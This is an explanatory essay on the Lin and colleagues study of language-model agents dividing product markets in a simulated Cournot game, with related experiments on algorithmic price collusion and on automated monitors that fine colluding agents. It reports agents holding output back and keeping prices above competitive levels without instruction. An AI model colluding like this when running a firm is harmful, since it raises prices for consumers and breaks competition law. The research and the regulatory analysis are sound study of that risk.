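# Market division by language model agents: the study by Lin and colleagues

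## What is market division, and how did Lin and colleagues test for it?

Market division is an arrangement in which firms that could compete each keep to their own part of the market. It is a form of collusion, in which competitors hold back from competing so that they all earn more. Firms can divide markets by territory, customer or product, according to Bona Law, a US antitrust law firm. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested for division by product. They put large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of two simulated firms that could each sell the same two goods. Nobody told the models to collude, and they had no way to message each other. The four researchers, all at the California Institute of Technology, posted the first version of the paper in September 2024 and a revised version, with other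 models, prompts and measures, in May 2025.

Suppose two bakeries on the same street could each sell both bread and cake. If the owners agree that one will sell only bread and the other only cake, they are colluding explicitly. If they never speak, but each avoids selling the other's product because they expect retaliation, they are colluding tacitly. They might also specialize without colluding, because one bakes better bread and the other better cake. A passer-by would see the same products in the windows in all three cases, and telling these cases apart is the main difficulty in interpreting the experiment.

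Explicit market division can be elaborate. *Market Division or Customer Allocation*, a guide for businesses from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes an operator of dialysis clinics that planned to buy five clinics from a competitor and pay it to close three more. The competitor also promised not to open any new clinics in the area for five years. According to the FTC, arrangements to divide markets are almost always illegal.

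If the firms competed only once, neither a promise nor a silent understanding would hold, because the bread bakery could add cake and take the extra profit without facing any consequences. An understanding can hold when they compete repeatedly. In the simplest model, called a trigger strategy, each firm cooperates until somebody breaks the pattern, then competes for good. A firm that expects this from its rival weighs one round of extra profit against lower profits in every later round, and keeps cooperating if it cares enough about the future. The same reasoning applies whether firms are keeping prices high or staying out of each other's products, and they don't need to communicate. But the threat of punishment must be credible, which means that a firm must find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment after its rival breaks the pattern.

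Researchers disagree about how much of this the word "collusion" implies. Lin and colleagues use a textbook definition, in which collusion is a tacit or explicit agreement to divide a market, set prices, limit production or limit opportunities. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, but notes a narrower sense in which the firms' behaviour must jointly sustain those prices. The narrower sense is the one that matters for the bakeries, because it excludes the pair who merely have different talents.

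### From pricing programs to language models

The worry about machines colluding is older than language models. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion*, from a 2017 meeting, listed the risk that algorithms would replace explicit collusion with tacit coordination. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave this worry its standard experimental form in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, where they had pairs of simple learning programs compete by setting prices.

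The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation, and after each round it updated the entry for the price it had just tried. In the main experiment, each program had 15 prices to choose from and stored only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations. At first it chose prices at random, but over time it settled on those with the highest estimates. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair of programs needed 850,000 rounds on average before its behaviour stopped changing. By then, profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn, depending on the settings.

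Calvano and colleagues were not satisfied with high prices alone. Waltman and Kaymak had reported in 2008 that Q-learning programs in a quantity-setting game produced less than the competitive amount, and even less when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Threats of punishment cannot work under those conditions, so the programs may simply have failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program lowered its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven rounds. The undercutting program ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

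That conclusion is now in dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the experiment with 1,024 pairs and obtained the same high prices and the same drop and return. But a forced price rise set off the same drop as a price cut, which is odd if the drop is a punishment. They also calculated the best possible plan of deviation against each program's final strategy, which raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average (10.4 per cent in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule). On their reading, prices stay high because the programs have stopped trying anything else. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a newer type of learning algorithm and found high prices supported by punishments; where the punishments were missing, a firm could usually gain only hundredths of a per cent by deviating. The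 finding of high prices therefore looks reliable, but what sustains them seems to depend on the algorithm and on which deviations one checks.

Q-learning is also less of a practical threat to consumers, because few firms would let a program experiment on real customers for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Language models don't need this training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the learning programs with language model agents. A language model agent is a large language model that a program calls repeatedly to make decisions, in this case to set one price per round. The market was otherwise similar to that of Calvano and colleagues.

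The numbers below are from the March 2026 version of their paper. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, the agent received a prompt with its costs, the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself the round before. It then explained its thinking, rewrote the notes and set a price. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 and compared two openings for the prompt, with 21 runs for each. Both included an instruction to seek the highest long-run profit. One added an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other added a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

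Agents given either opening priced above the competitive level. In units where production costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Agents reminded about lower prices charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. Agents warned about profitability charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability prompt in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, compared with profits of 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly.

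Unlike Q-learning agents, language model agents also write down their reasons. Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for the phrase "price war" or "pricing war" and found it in 239 of 88,419 sentences, nearly always as something to avoid. Because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, they also reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, so the written concern has a modest effect on prices, though the agents rarely state it explicitly. The agents also tended to follow each other's prices down and up, more strongly with the profitability prompt. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with reward and punishment, but they observed it in ordinary play, without the forced price cuts used in the Q-learning experiment.

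Lin and colleagues kept the basic design, including the notes from one round to the next, but changed the market in two ways. Their firms choose quantities, and the total quantity sets the price. This is called Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century economist who first analysed it, and it suits commodities such as crude oil or coal. Their firms can also sell two goods. With one good, firms can collude only by restraining its price or output, but with two, each firm can take one good and leave the other to its rival. Fish and colleagues cite similar earlier work by Banchio and Mantegazza, in which Q-learning programs in an auction of several items ended up dividing them. Lin and colleagues were the first to put language model agents in a Cournot market.

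### The rules of the game

Two firms can each make product A and product B, and customers see no difference between one firm's product A and the other's. The two products have separate markets with the same price rule:

price = 100 − Q/2

Q is the two firms' total output of that good, so two extra units from either firm lower the price by 1 for both firms. A unit costs a firm either 40 or 50 to make, and a firm can make at most 100 units a round across both goods. Its profit on each good is its output times the difference between the price and its unit cost.

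A game lasts 50 rounds, but the agents do not know the number. This matters for tacit collusion because firms that knew which round was last would compete in it, since nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would compete in that one too, and so on back to the first round.

In each round the agent receives one long prompt. It contains the firm's own unit costs and capacity, and an explanation in words that the total output of all firms determines each price. Next are two files that the agent wrote in the previous round, PLANS for strategies to try and INSIGHTS for what it has learned. The market history follows, covering up to 30 earlier rounds in the first version. For each product, it lists the market price and the firm's cost, output, market share and profit. The agent replies with observations, new text for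 both files, and its quantities of A and B. The simulation adds up the two firms' quantities, calculates prices and profits, and starts the next round.

The agent never sees the price formula, the rival's costs or profits, or even how many rivals it has. But it can infer a good deal from its market share. A firm that sells 35 units and has 70 per cent of the market can work out that 50 units were on sale, and a firm that has had a product to itself will notice a newcomer at once because its share falls below 100 per cent. Any threat of retaliation depends on firms being able to detect their rivals' moves in this way.

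### What competition and collusion would look like

Lin and colleagues compare the agents' choices with two theoretical outcomes. The Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the benchmark for no collusion, is the set of quantities at which no firm can raise its profit in a single round by changing its own output. The full-collusion benchmark is the set of quantities that maximises the two firms' joint profit, as if one monopolist owned both. The paper gives the formulas and draws the benchmarks as lines in its charts. The values here are calculated by hand from those formulas.

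The most revealing case is the one in which each firm makes a different good more cheaply, at 40 a unit against its rival's 50. In each market, let q₁ be the output of the lower-cost firm and q₂ that of the higher-cost firm. The lower-cost firm earns (100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁, which is largest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. The same step for its rival gives q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold only at q₁ = 46.7 and q₂ = 26.7. The price is then 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round from the two markets combined.

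A monopolist who owned both firms would make each good only where it costs 40, so full collusion in this case is complete market division. The most profitable output is then 60 units per market, at a price of 70, and each firm earns a profit of 1,800.

Lin and colleagues use three measures to place real play between these points. In the first version, they rely on the coefficient of variation (CV), which shows how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two goods. It is the standard deviation of the firm's two quantities divided by their mean. For two goods, this equals the difference between the quantities divided by their sum, so 0 is an even split and 1 is complete specialisation. In the revised version, they also measure the markets. The concentration index (HHI, for Herfindahl–Hirschman index) is the sum of the squared market shares in one market. With two firms, it runs from 0.5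 for equal shares to 1 for a monopoly. The consumer surplus ratio (CSR) divides consumers' gain from trade by their gain at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, so a value below 1 means consumers are worse off than at that equilibrium. With this price rule, consumers gain Q²/4 in each market.

| Case | Output per market | Price | Profit per firm | CV | HHI | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 40 and 50, Cournot–Nash | 46.7 + 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1 |
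| Costs 40 and 50, full collusion | 60 + 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both costs 50, Cournot–Nash | 33.3 + 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both costs 50, complete division | 50 + 0 | 75 | 1,250 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

When the firms' costs differ, competition alone would produce some specialisation, with a CV of 0.27 even without collusion. Only specialisation well beyond that needs another explanation. This problem does not arise when costs are equal, because neither firm has a cost reason to prefer one good. But equal-cost firms can collude fully without dividing the market. If both firms made 25 units of each good, they would also earn 1,250 apiece, and the HHI would stay at 0.5.

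Complete division does not always hurt consumers, either. If the firms' costs differ and the only producer of a good makes 80 units, more than the 73.3 that the two firms would make together at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the HHI is 1 but the CSR is 1.19. Consumers are better off than under competition, and the firm earns less than a profit-maximizing monopolist would. Judging the effect on consumers therefore requires the CSR or the price, because the CV and the HHI only measure how production is divided.

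The formulas also show how much a firm gains by breaking a division, and how much punishment would deter it. When costs differ and each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper good, a firm that enters its rival's market does best with 20 units. This lowers the price there from 70 to 60 and earns the firm an extra 200 in that round. If both firms then go back to Cournot–Nash quantities, the entrant earns 356 less per round than it did before it entered, so a single round of retaliation more than cancels the gain. With equal costs of 50, the gain from entry is larger, at about 313, and the return to competition lowers the entrant's profit by only 139 a round, so retaliation would have to last three rounds to make entry unprofitable.

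## What did the agents do, and was it collusion?

In the first version of the experiment, the agents specialised heavily, but their customers paid less than they would have under ordinary competition. Lin and colleagues ran this version with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. When each firm could make a different good more cheaply, for 40 a unit instead of 50, both shifted towards their cheaper good. Specialisation exceeded the Cournot–Nash level in all ten runs. In eight, each firm settled near 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other.

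Lin and colleagues treated this specialisation as the mark of collusion. It is hard to call it collusive, though, because firms earn slightly less than at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium and consumers are about a third better off. With 80 units from one firm and 5 from the other, each market receives 85 units, so the price is 100 − 85/2 = 57.5. A firm earns 80 × 17.5 = 1,400 on the good it produces more cheaply and 5 × 7.5 = 37.5 on the other. The total is about 1,438, compared with 1,444 at the equilibrium. Consumer surplus in each market is 85²/4, or about 1,806, compared with 1,344 at the equilibrium, which gives a CSR of about 1.34.

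The firms also didn't need a threat to mostly keep out of each other's goods. Against a rival that makes 80 units, the higher-cost firm does best by making 10, which earns it 50 a round. If it makes 5 instead, it gives up only 12.50. The lower-cost firm makes the more expensive mistake. Against a rival that makes 5 units, it would do best by making 57.5, which would earn it 1,653 on that good instead of the 1,400 it earns by making 80. Colluding firms hold output back, whereas these firms made far too much.

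Lin and colleagues noticed the over-production. In one run they chart, one firm took over the market for product A and settled near the quantity a monopolist would choose, while the other firm kept over-producing product B. Buyers of A were worse off, and buyers of B probably got a bargain.

With equal costs, the firms split their output roughly evenly between the goods. When both goods cost 40, the split hardly changed during the game. When both cost 50, output in one charted run drifted from the Cournot–Nash quantities towards the monopoly quantities, so prices rose. This is the first version's clearest sign of firms jointly restraining output, and it involved very little market division. Specialisation in that run was low but still significantly above the Cournot–Nash value. That difference is weak evidence of market division, because the Cournot–Nash value of the CV is 0 in this case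 and the CV cannot be negative, so even random variation in the split between the two goods would push the average above it.

The first version also included a price-setting game, which is not in the revised version. Each firm started with $8,500 and a unit cost of $100 for both goods. It could pay $10,000 to cut the unit cost of one good to $80, and another $10,000 to cut it to $50. Lin and colleagues told the agents in the prompt, in capital letters, that they did not need to sell both products, and advised a firm that was losing on one to concentrate on the other. They added the reminder because agents often wrongly believed they had to sell both. Even with this encouragement, the firms divided the market in only two of ten runs, investing in different goods and each monopolising one. In seven runs, one firm pulled so far ahead that it could invest in both goods and monopolise them. In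 the remaining run, both firms sold both goods at the same price, above the competitive level, and shared the profits evenly.

### The revised version

Lin and colleagues make a better case for collusion in the revised version, mainly because they added a measure of what happened to consumers. They tested six models: OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model played only against a copy of itself.

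Their leading example is a GPT-4.1 run with costs of 40 and 50. Each firm had one good to itself (an HHI of 1.0 in both markets), and the CSR was about 0.726, so consumers gained about 27 per cent less than at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. If both markets looked alike, that CSR would correspond to about 62.5 units of each good at a price near 68.8. Each firm would earn about 1,797 a round, almost exactly the 1,800 it would earn under full collusion.

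The table compares this run with the typical run of the first version and with a hypothetical case in which the firms specialise completely but keep total output at the Cournot–Nash level. The prices and profits are calculated by hand from the price rule.

| Pattern, with costs of 40 and 50 | Output per market | Price | Profit per firm | HHI | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical run, first version | 80 + 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
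| Complete specialisation at Cournot–Nash total output | 73.3 + 0 | 63.3 | 1,711 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 run, revised version | about 62.5 + 0 | 68.8 | 1,797 | 1 | 0.73 |

In the hypothetical case, profits rise by 267 per firm and consumers lose nothing. The whole gain comes from moving 26.7 units of each good to the firm that makes them for 10 less per unit. The firms are like the two bakeries with different talents, yet their HHI is the same as a cartel's. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), who repeated the game with newer models in *Institutional AI*, still count specialisation and concentration beyond the Cournot–Nash level as signs of collusion.

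The argument for collusion therefore depends on the CSR, and the six models differed on it. Lin and colleagues present each model's results in charts, without figures in the text. They report that many of the models could divide markets, but only a few limited production at consumers' expense. Where models specialised without harming consumers, they behaved as one would expect of firms that simply make what they are good at. Lin and colleagues reply that regulators should not wait for every model to collude, since any realistic scenario in which agents learn to do so is reason for concern. That seems right as a standard for concern, but meeting it still requires at least one case of actual collusion.

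Lin and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. GPT-4.1 played five runs at each of three temperatures (0.2, 0.6 and 1.0) for each of two cost settings, 30 runs in all. They report that the HHI and CSR differed significantly from their Cournot–Nash values. Here too the text contains no averages, so it doesn't show how large the differences were or how much the five runs in each condition varied.

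Here, "significantly" means that the average in a run probably differs from the Cournot–Nash value. Quantities in neighbouring rounds are similar, so Lin and colleagues could not treat 50 rounds as 50 independent observations. They cut each run into blocks of seven consecutive rounds, drew blocks at random to build 10,000 artificial runs, and measured how much the average varied. A significant result does not identify the cause of the difference, and firms that specialised for efficiency would pass the HHI test as easily as firms that colluded.

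The strongest evidence against the efficiency explanation comes from a run in which the costs were nearly equal. Each firm could make one good for 49 and the other for 50, and GPT-4.1 still reached what Lin and colleagues call a collusive outcome, though they again give no figures in the text. At the Cournot–Nash equilibrium for these costs, a firm would make 34.7 units of its cheaper good and 32.7 of the other, so competition alone would produce almost no specialisation. Moving all production of each good to the firm that makes it more cheaply would save only about 33 a round per firm. Restricting output is worth much more, because full collusion would raise each firm's profit from about 1,134 to 1,301.

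Even so, a cost difference of 1 could matter apart from the money it saves, because each agent can treat its cheaper good as "its own". Both agents are copies of the same model and read mirror-image prompts, so if the model tends at all to favour the cheaper good, the two copies will favour different goods. They could then end up with one good each without either having thought about the other.

The prompt makes this more likely. In the revised version, but not the first, it includes a remark that producing little or none of a good may be justified, especially when its cost is high. Lin and colleagues describe their prompts as intentionally vague, and the remark is not an instruction to collude, but it does suggest the behaviour that Lin and colleagues then count as market division. An agent that follows it literally would drop the good that costs 50 whether the other one costs 40 or 49.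 The remark does not give a firm a reason to hold back output of the good that it keeps, but a firm that has a market to itself will do so anyway, because the monopoly quantity is its most profitable choice. Once each firm has dropped a good, high prices follow without further coordination.

Lin and colleagues did not run the revised game without the remark, so its effect is unknown. Wording did affect the pricing agents of Fish and colleagues. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had Google's Gemini play a similar two-good game for ten rounds under each of two prompts. The agents split the market completely by the second round with a neutral prompt about efficiency, and had partly specialised by the fifth with a prompt about dominating the competitor. The test was very small, but experience of retaliation can hardly explain a split by the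 second round, because there had been almost no time for any.

### Why would a firm stay out?

However a division comes about, we still need to explain why it lasts. Each firm can see the market price of the good it has given up. If that price is 70 and the firm can make the good for 50, it is passing up a profit every round. Lin and colleagues write that agents "never re-enter a market once they have exited", and infer that the agents implicitly understand that their rival would retaliate.

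Staying out of a rival's market can be rational. Economists have studied this kind of restraint since at least *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990), which examined when contact across several markets helps firms collude. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) applied the idea to firms that collude by staying out of each other's markets. In its model, if a firm enters a rival's market, the rival punishes it by entering the firm's own market.

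The same logic applies in the game of Lin and colleagues. With costs of 40 and 50, a firm that breaks a fully collusive division gains 200 once and, if competition then returns for good, loses 356 in every later round. How much those losses matter depends on the firm's patience, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. Profit in the next round counts δ times as much as profit now, profit in the round after that δ² times as much, and so on. The later losses together are worth 356 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Staying out pays if this is at least 200, that is, if δ is 0.36 or more.

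That condition is not demanding. With equal costs of 50, an agent gains more by re-entering and loses less when competition returns, so the threshold rises to 0.69. With costs of 49 and 50, it is about 0.64. An agent that literally followed the instruction to maximise long-run profit would have a δ close to 1, which is above all three thresholds.

Cost differences complicate the evidence because they give firms an innocent reason to specialise and also make a collusive division easier to sustain. According to a summary by Neubauer (1999), Bernheim and Whinston found that when firms have different costs, contact across markets lets them develop "spheres of influence" that support higher prices and profits.

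When costs are equal, however, an even split (25 units of each good per firm) is as profitable as dividing the market and easier to sustain. A firm that broke the split would gain about 156 for one round across both markets, so the threshold is only 0.53. Belleflamme and Bloch likewise found, in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, that two firms in Cournot competition sustain output quotas more easily than market sharing unless the fixed cost of serving each market is high. This game has no fixed cost. The equal-cost run in the first version, with an even split and shrinking output, looks more like quotas than like division.

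All these thresholds assume that the rival would retaliate by entering the other firm's market. If it only adjusted its output in the market that the other firm had entered, then with costs of 40 and 50 the entrant would keep its own monopoly and also earn about 356 a round in its rival's market, for as long as the game lasted. If the rival entered in return, the entrant would end up losing 356 a round. The case for staying out depends entirely on which response the agent should expect.

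The agents knew so little about their rivals that they would have struggled to work this out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody clearly understands how language models weigh future profits. They appeal to the folk theorem of game theory, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of average profits in an endlessly repeated game. But the theorem shows only that collusion is possible, and the competitive outcome is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

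The agents may also have stayed out of markets because they stopped experimenting. The first version's prompt told them to explore many strategies and to "lock in" on one only once they were confident that it was the most profitable. An agent that has found a comfortable profit on one good may lock in and never try the other again. The revised version shows agents the last 15 rounds instead of up to 30. After 15 rounds outside a market, an agent no longer sees any record of its own sales there and must rely on its notes to know why it left.

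### What the agents wrote

The paper's first version includes an extract from the notes of a firm with unequal costs, written just after it had stopped making product B. The firm planned to make between 70 and 85 units of A and, for B, to "only consider production if the market price forecast is consistently above $55". If B cost this firm 50, as its choice of goods suggests, this rule simply compares price with cost. The extract contains nothing about retaliation. A firm that followed the rule would return to a market where a colluding rival held the price at 70.

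A firm in the price-setting game decided to stop selling product A temporarily and "strategize a potential re-entry plan". An appendix to the revised version also reproduces notes in which an agent plans to return to a market it has left. These plans don't strictly contradict the researchers' claim that agents never re-entered, because the agents may not have carried them out. But they fit badly with the idea that the agents regarded the other market as off limits, because an agent that is waiting for a better price is making an ordinary business decision.

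A few extracts cannot settle the matter either way, because an agent may write about things it never does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, compared what pricing agents wrote with how they reacted when the researchers forced a rival to cut its price. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and several models with downloadable weights did so in up to 16 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Notes can suggest what to test, so a note about retaliation would have been a reason to test for it.

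Lin and colleagues did not run that test. They never forced a firm back into its rival's market to see what the rival would do. Byford and Gans describe a real case of such an entry. An Australian publisher, Waikerie, began selling its newspaper and advertising space in Mannum, a town that its competitor Rural Press regarded as its own. Rural Press wrote to say that it might have to expand into new areas if this continued, and Waikerie promptly left. Its retreat showed that the threat of retaliation had been keeping the two publishers apart. If the agents never re-entered, as Lin and colleagues report, their rivals never had an occasion to retaliate, and nobody knows whether they would have.

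## Have later experiments found the same behaviour?

Newer language models also specialise heavily in the two-good game. Whether they collude is less clear, because the researchers who repeated the experiment scored how the firms divided production, not what customers paid.

### The same game with newer models

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rebuilt the first version's game with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. In the first condition, nothing restrained the agents' pursuit of profit. In the second, the prompt banned collusion, market division and holding back output. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and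 suspensions.

In their sample prompt, unlike those of Lin and colleagues, the agent learns that it has exactly one competitor, and the market history lists the total output of each good, so the agent can subtract its own output to find its rival's. The prompt also lacks the remark, in Lin and colleagues' revised version, that making little or none of a good may be justified, so heavy specialisation doesn't depend on that hint.

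Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sorted the runs into five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). They calculated how far the CV and the HHI exceeded their Cournot–Nash values, using the CV of the more specialised of the two firms. A run counts as severe if the CV is more than 150 per cent above its Cournot–Nash value, if the HHI is more than 80 per cent above, or if the CV is more than 100 per cent above and the HHI more than 50 per cent above.

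These thresholds are easier to picture as shares of output. With costs of 40 and 50, as in the sample prompt, a firm's cheaper good already makes up 64 per cent of its output at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. The second column below gives the share, calculated by hand, at which the CV alone puts a run in each tier. The other columns show where the runs ended up.

| Tier | Output in cheaper good | No regulation | Written ban | Automatic penalties |
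|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | above 64% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | above 67% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | above 74% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | above 84% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

A firm can exceed the 84 per cent mark without harming anyone. Suppose each firm makes 62 units of its cheaper good and 11.3 of the other. Each market then receives 73.3 units at the same price as in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, but the run counts as severe. The typical run from Lin and colleagues' first version, with 80 units and 5, would also count as severe, although consumers were about a third better off. The main results of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues include profits but not prices or consumer surplus. Half of the unregulated runs were severe, and these could include cartels, efficient specialists or firms that made too much.

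The written ban made little difference overall. With it, 40 of the 90 runs were severe, compared with 45 without it. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. One possible reason is that the ban prohibited agents from specialising in one product and leaving the other to a competitor, but agents were also told in it to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, which favours some specialisation when costs differ.

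The automatic penalties worked much better, at least by this measure, with only five severe runs. The monitoring program checked for high concentration and specialisation, and for firms changing output in step or keeping their outputs close together for several rounds. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200, and as a last resort shut it out of the market for a few rounds. Across the 90 runs it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. Notices in the prompt advised the agents to diversify across goods, and a firm could not get relief while the HHI was above 0.65.

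The fines therefore targeted the same measures as the score. The experiment shows that agents specialise less when specialising costs them money, and that a penalty changes their behaviour where a prohibition does not. It doesn't show that customers paid less. If the firms' production costs differ, such fines could raise the total cost of production, because they shift production of each good towards the firm with the higher cost.

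Lin and colleagues' revised version always paired a model with a copy of itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested mixed pairs, and found similar tiers whether the models were the same (2.80 to 3.20 on average without regulation) or different (2.93 to 3.60). The behaviour therefore doesn't require identical models, but a habit that all these models share, such as favouring whichever good is cheaper to make, would still produce the same result.

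All three were fast, inexpensive models from 2025. They are newer than the models in the first version of Lin and colleagues' study, but a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

### Different models and more firms

Other experiments have varied the models and the number of firms in price-setting games. Each firm in these games sells a single product, so the agents can't divide the market by product. The results bear on the more general question of how easily language model agents keep prices high when the agents run on different models or the market has more than two firms.

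Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the market of Calvano and colleagues and a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. They stated in each prompt how much the agent should value future profit. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price of 1.47. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price. When one agent of each kind competed, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive price.

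Unequal information had a larger effect. If one of two patient agents could not see the other's past prices, the increase shrank to 7 per cent. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent without this information held its price at 1.60 while its better-informed rival undercut it at 1.55. One would expect this if collusion relies on punishment, since a firm can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. In the two-good game, an agent's own market share gives it this information.

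Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of agents, and reported prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they compared all these markets with the competitive price for two firms. The competitive price falls as firms are added, so their comparison understates how far prices exceeded the competitive level in the larger markets. The last two columns below are recalculated from the same demand formula.

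| Patient agents | Average price | Reported increase | Competitive price for that number of firms | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

High prices were still harder to reach with more firms. Four agents needed 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two, and five agents never settled within 1,000 rounds. The price reported for five agents is the lowest in the final round, so it probably understates what they typically charged. Three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three firms would have charged. But 2.00 is also a round number and twice the unit cost, so they may have chosen it for simpler reasons.

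Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran four-firm markets with low-cost models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The 11 combinations had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Every combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the firms captured, where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit.

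The results depended heavily on the model. Four Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the gain and four Gemini agents 72 per cent, but four DeepSeek agents captured only 24 per cent. Four GPT agents earned less than they would have under competition because their prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so consumers did not benefit either.

Markets that mixed models captured 31 per cent of the gain on average and single-model markets 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents captured 73 per cent, well above the 48 per cent average of those models' own markets, while two Claude and two DeepSeek agents captured 33 per cent, below their average of 52. The drop was clearest with one agent of each model, which together captured 2 per cent. Lee cautions that the results for individual pairs of models are weak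 after allowing for the number of comparisons.

Lee traces much of this to opening prices. In every run, every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell during the first 30 rounds and then, in markets without GPT agents, mostly stopped moving. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Agents can evidently keep to a pattern that nobody is enforcing and that earns them less than competing would. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a threat from the fact that Lin and colleagues' agents stayed out of markets they had left.

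The two papers varied different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether diversity protects consumers. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' preferences and the information available to them, and both changes lowered prices. When they paired their model with a smaller one of 14 billion parameters, prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level, which is consistent with Lee's results. Their strongest evidence for diversity comes from pairing a language model agent with a Q-learning program, because the two never settled on a common price.

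Their results differ more on the number of firms. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, four DeepSeek agents reached prices about 42 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Lee's four Claude agents got 80 per cent of the way and settled within 15 rounds. Keppo and colleagues used a model that reasons at length before answering and gave it up to 100 rounds of history. Lee turned reasoning down as far as each provider allowed and showed the agents 20 rounds. Because the setups differ in so many ways, one can't say how much of the gap comes from the model itself.

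Results on written bans also conflict. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, and two patient agents then cut their prices from 57 per cent above the competitive level to almost the cost of production. The same model specialised more under the ban used by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Agents that set prices have an obvious way to comply, which is to charge less. In the two-good game, GPT-5 Mini might have responded to the ban by making more of its cheaper good, which would both lower the price and raise the collusion tier. Measuring consumer surplus would have settled this.

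### Would a rival retaliate?

None of these experiments forced a firm to break the pattern. Tran and Yu did this, using copies of a running market. They saved the market together with the agents' histories, notes and upcoming random draws, and then made one firm in the copy cut its price by 10 per cent for a single round. Both versions then continued, and any systematic difference in the rival's later prices came from the cut. (OpenAI's models reproduce random draws only approximately, which adds noise to the comparison but no bias.)

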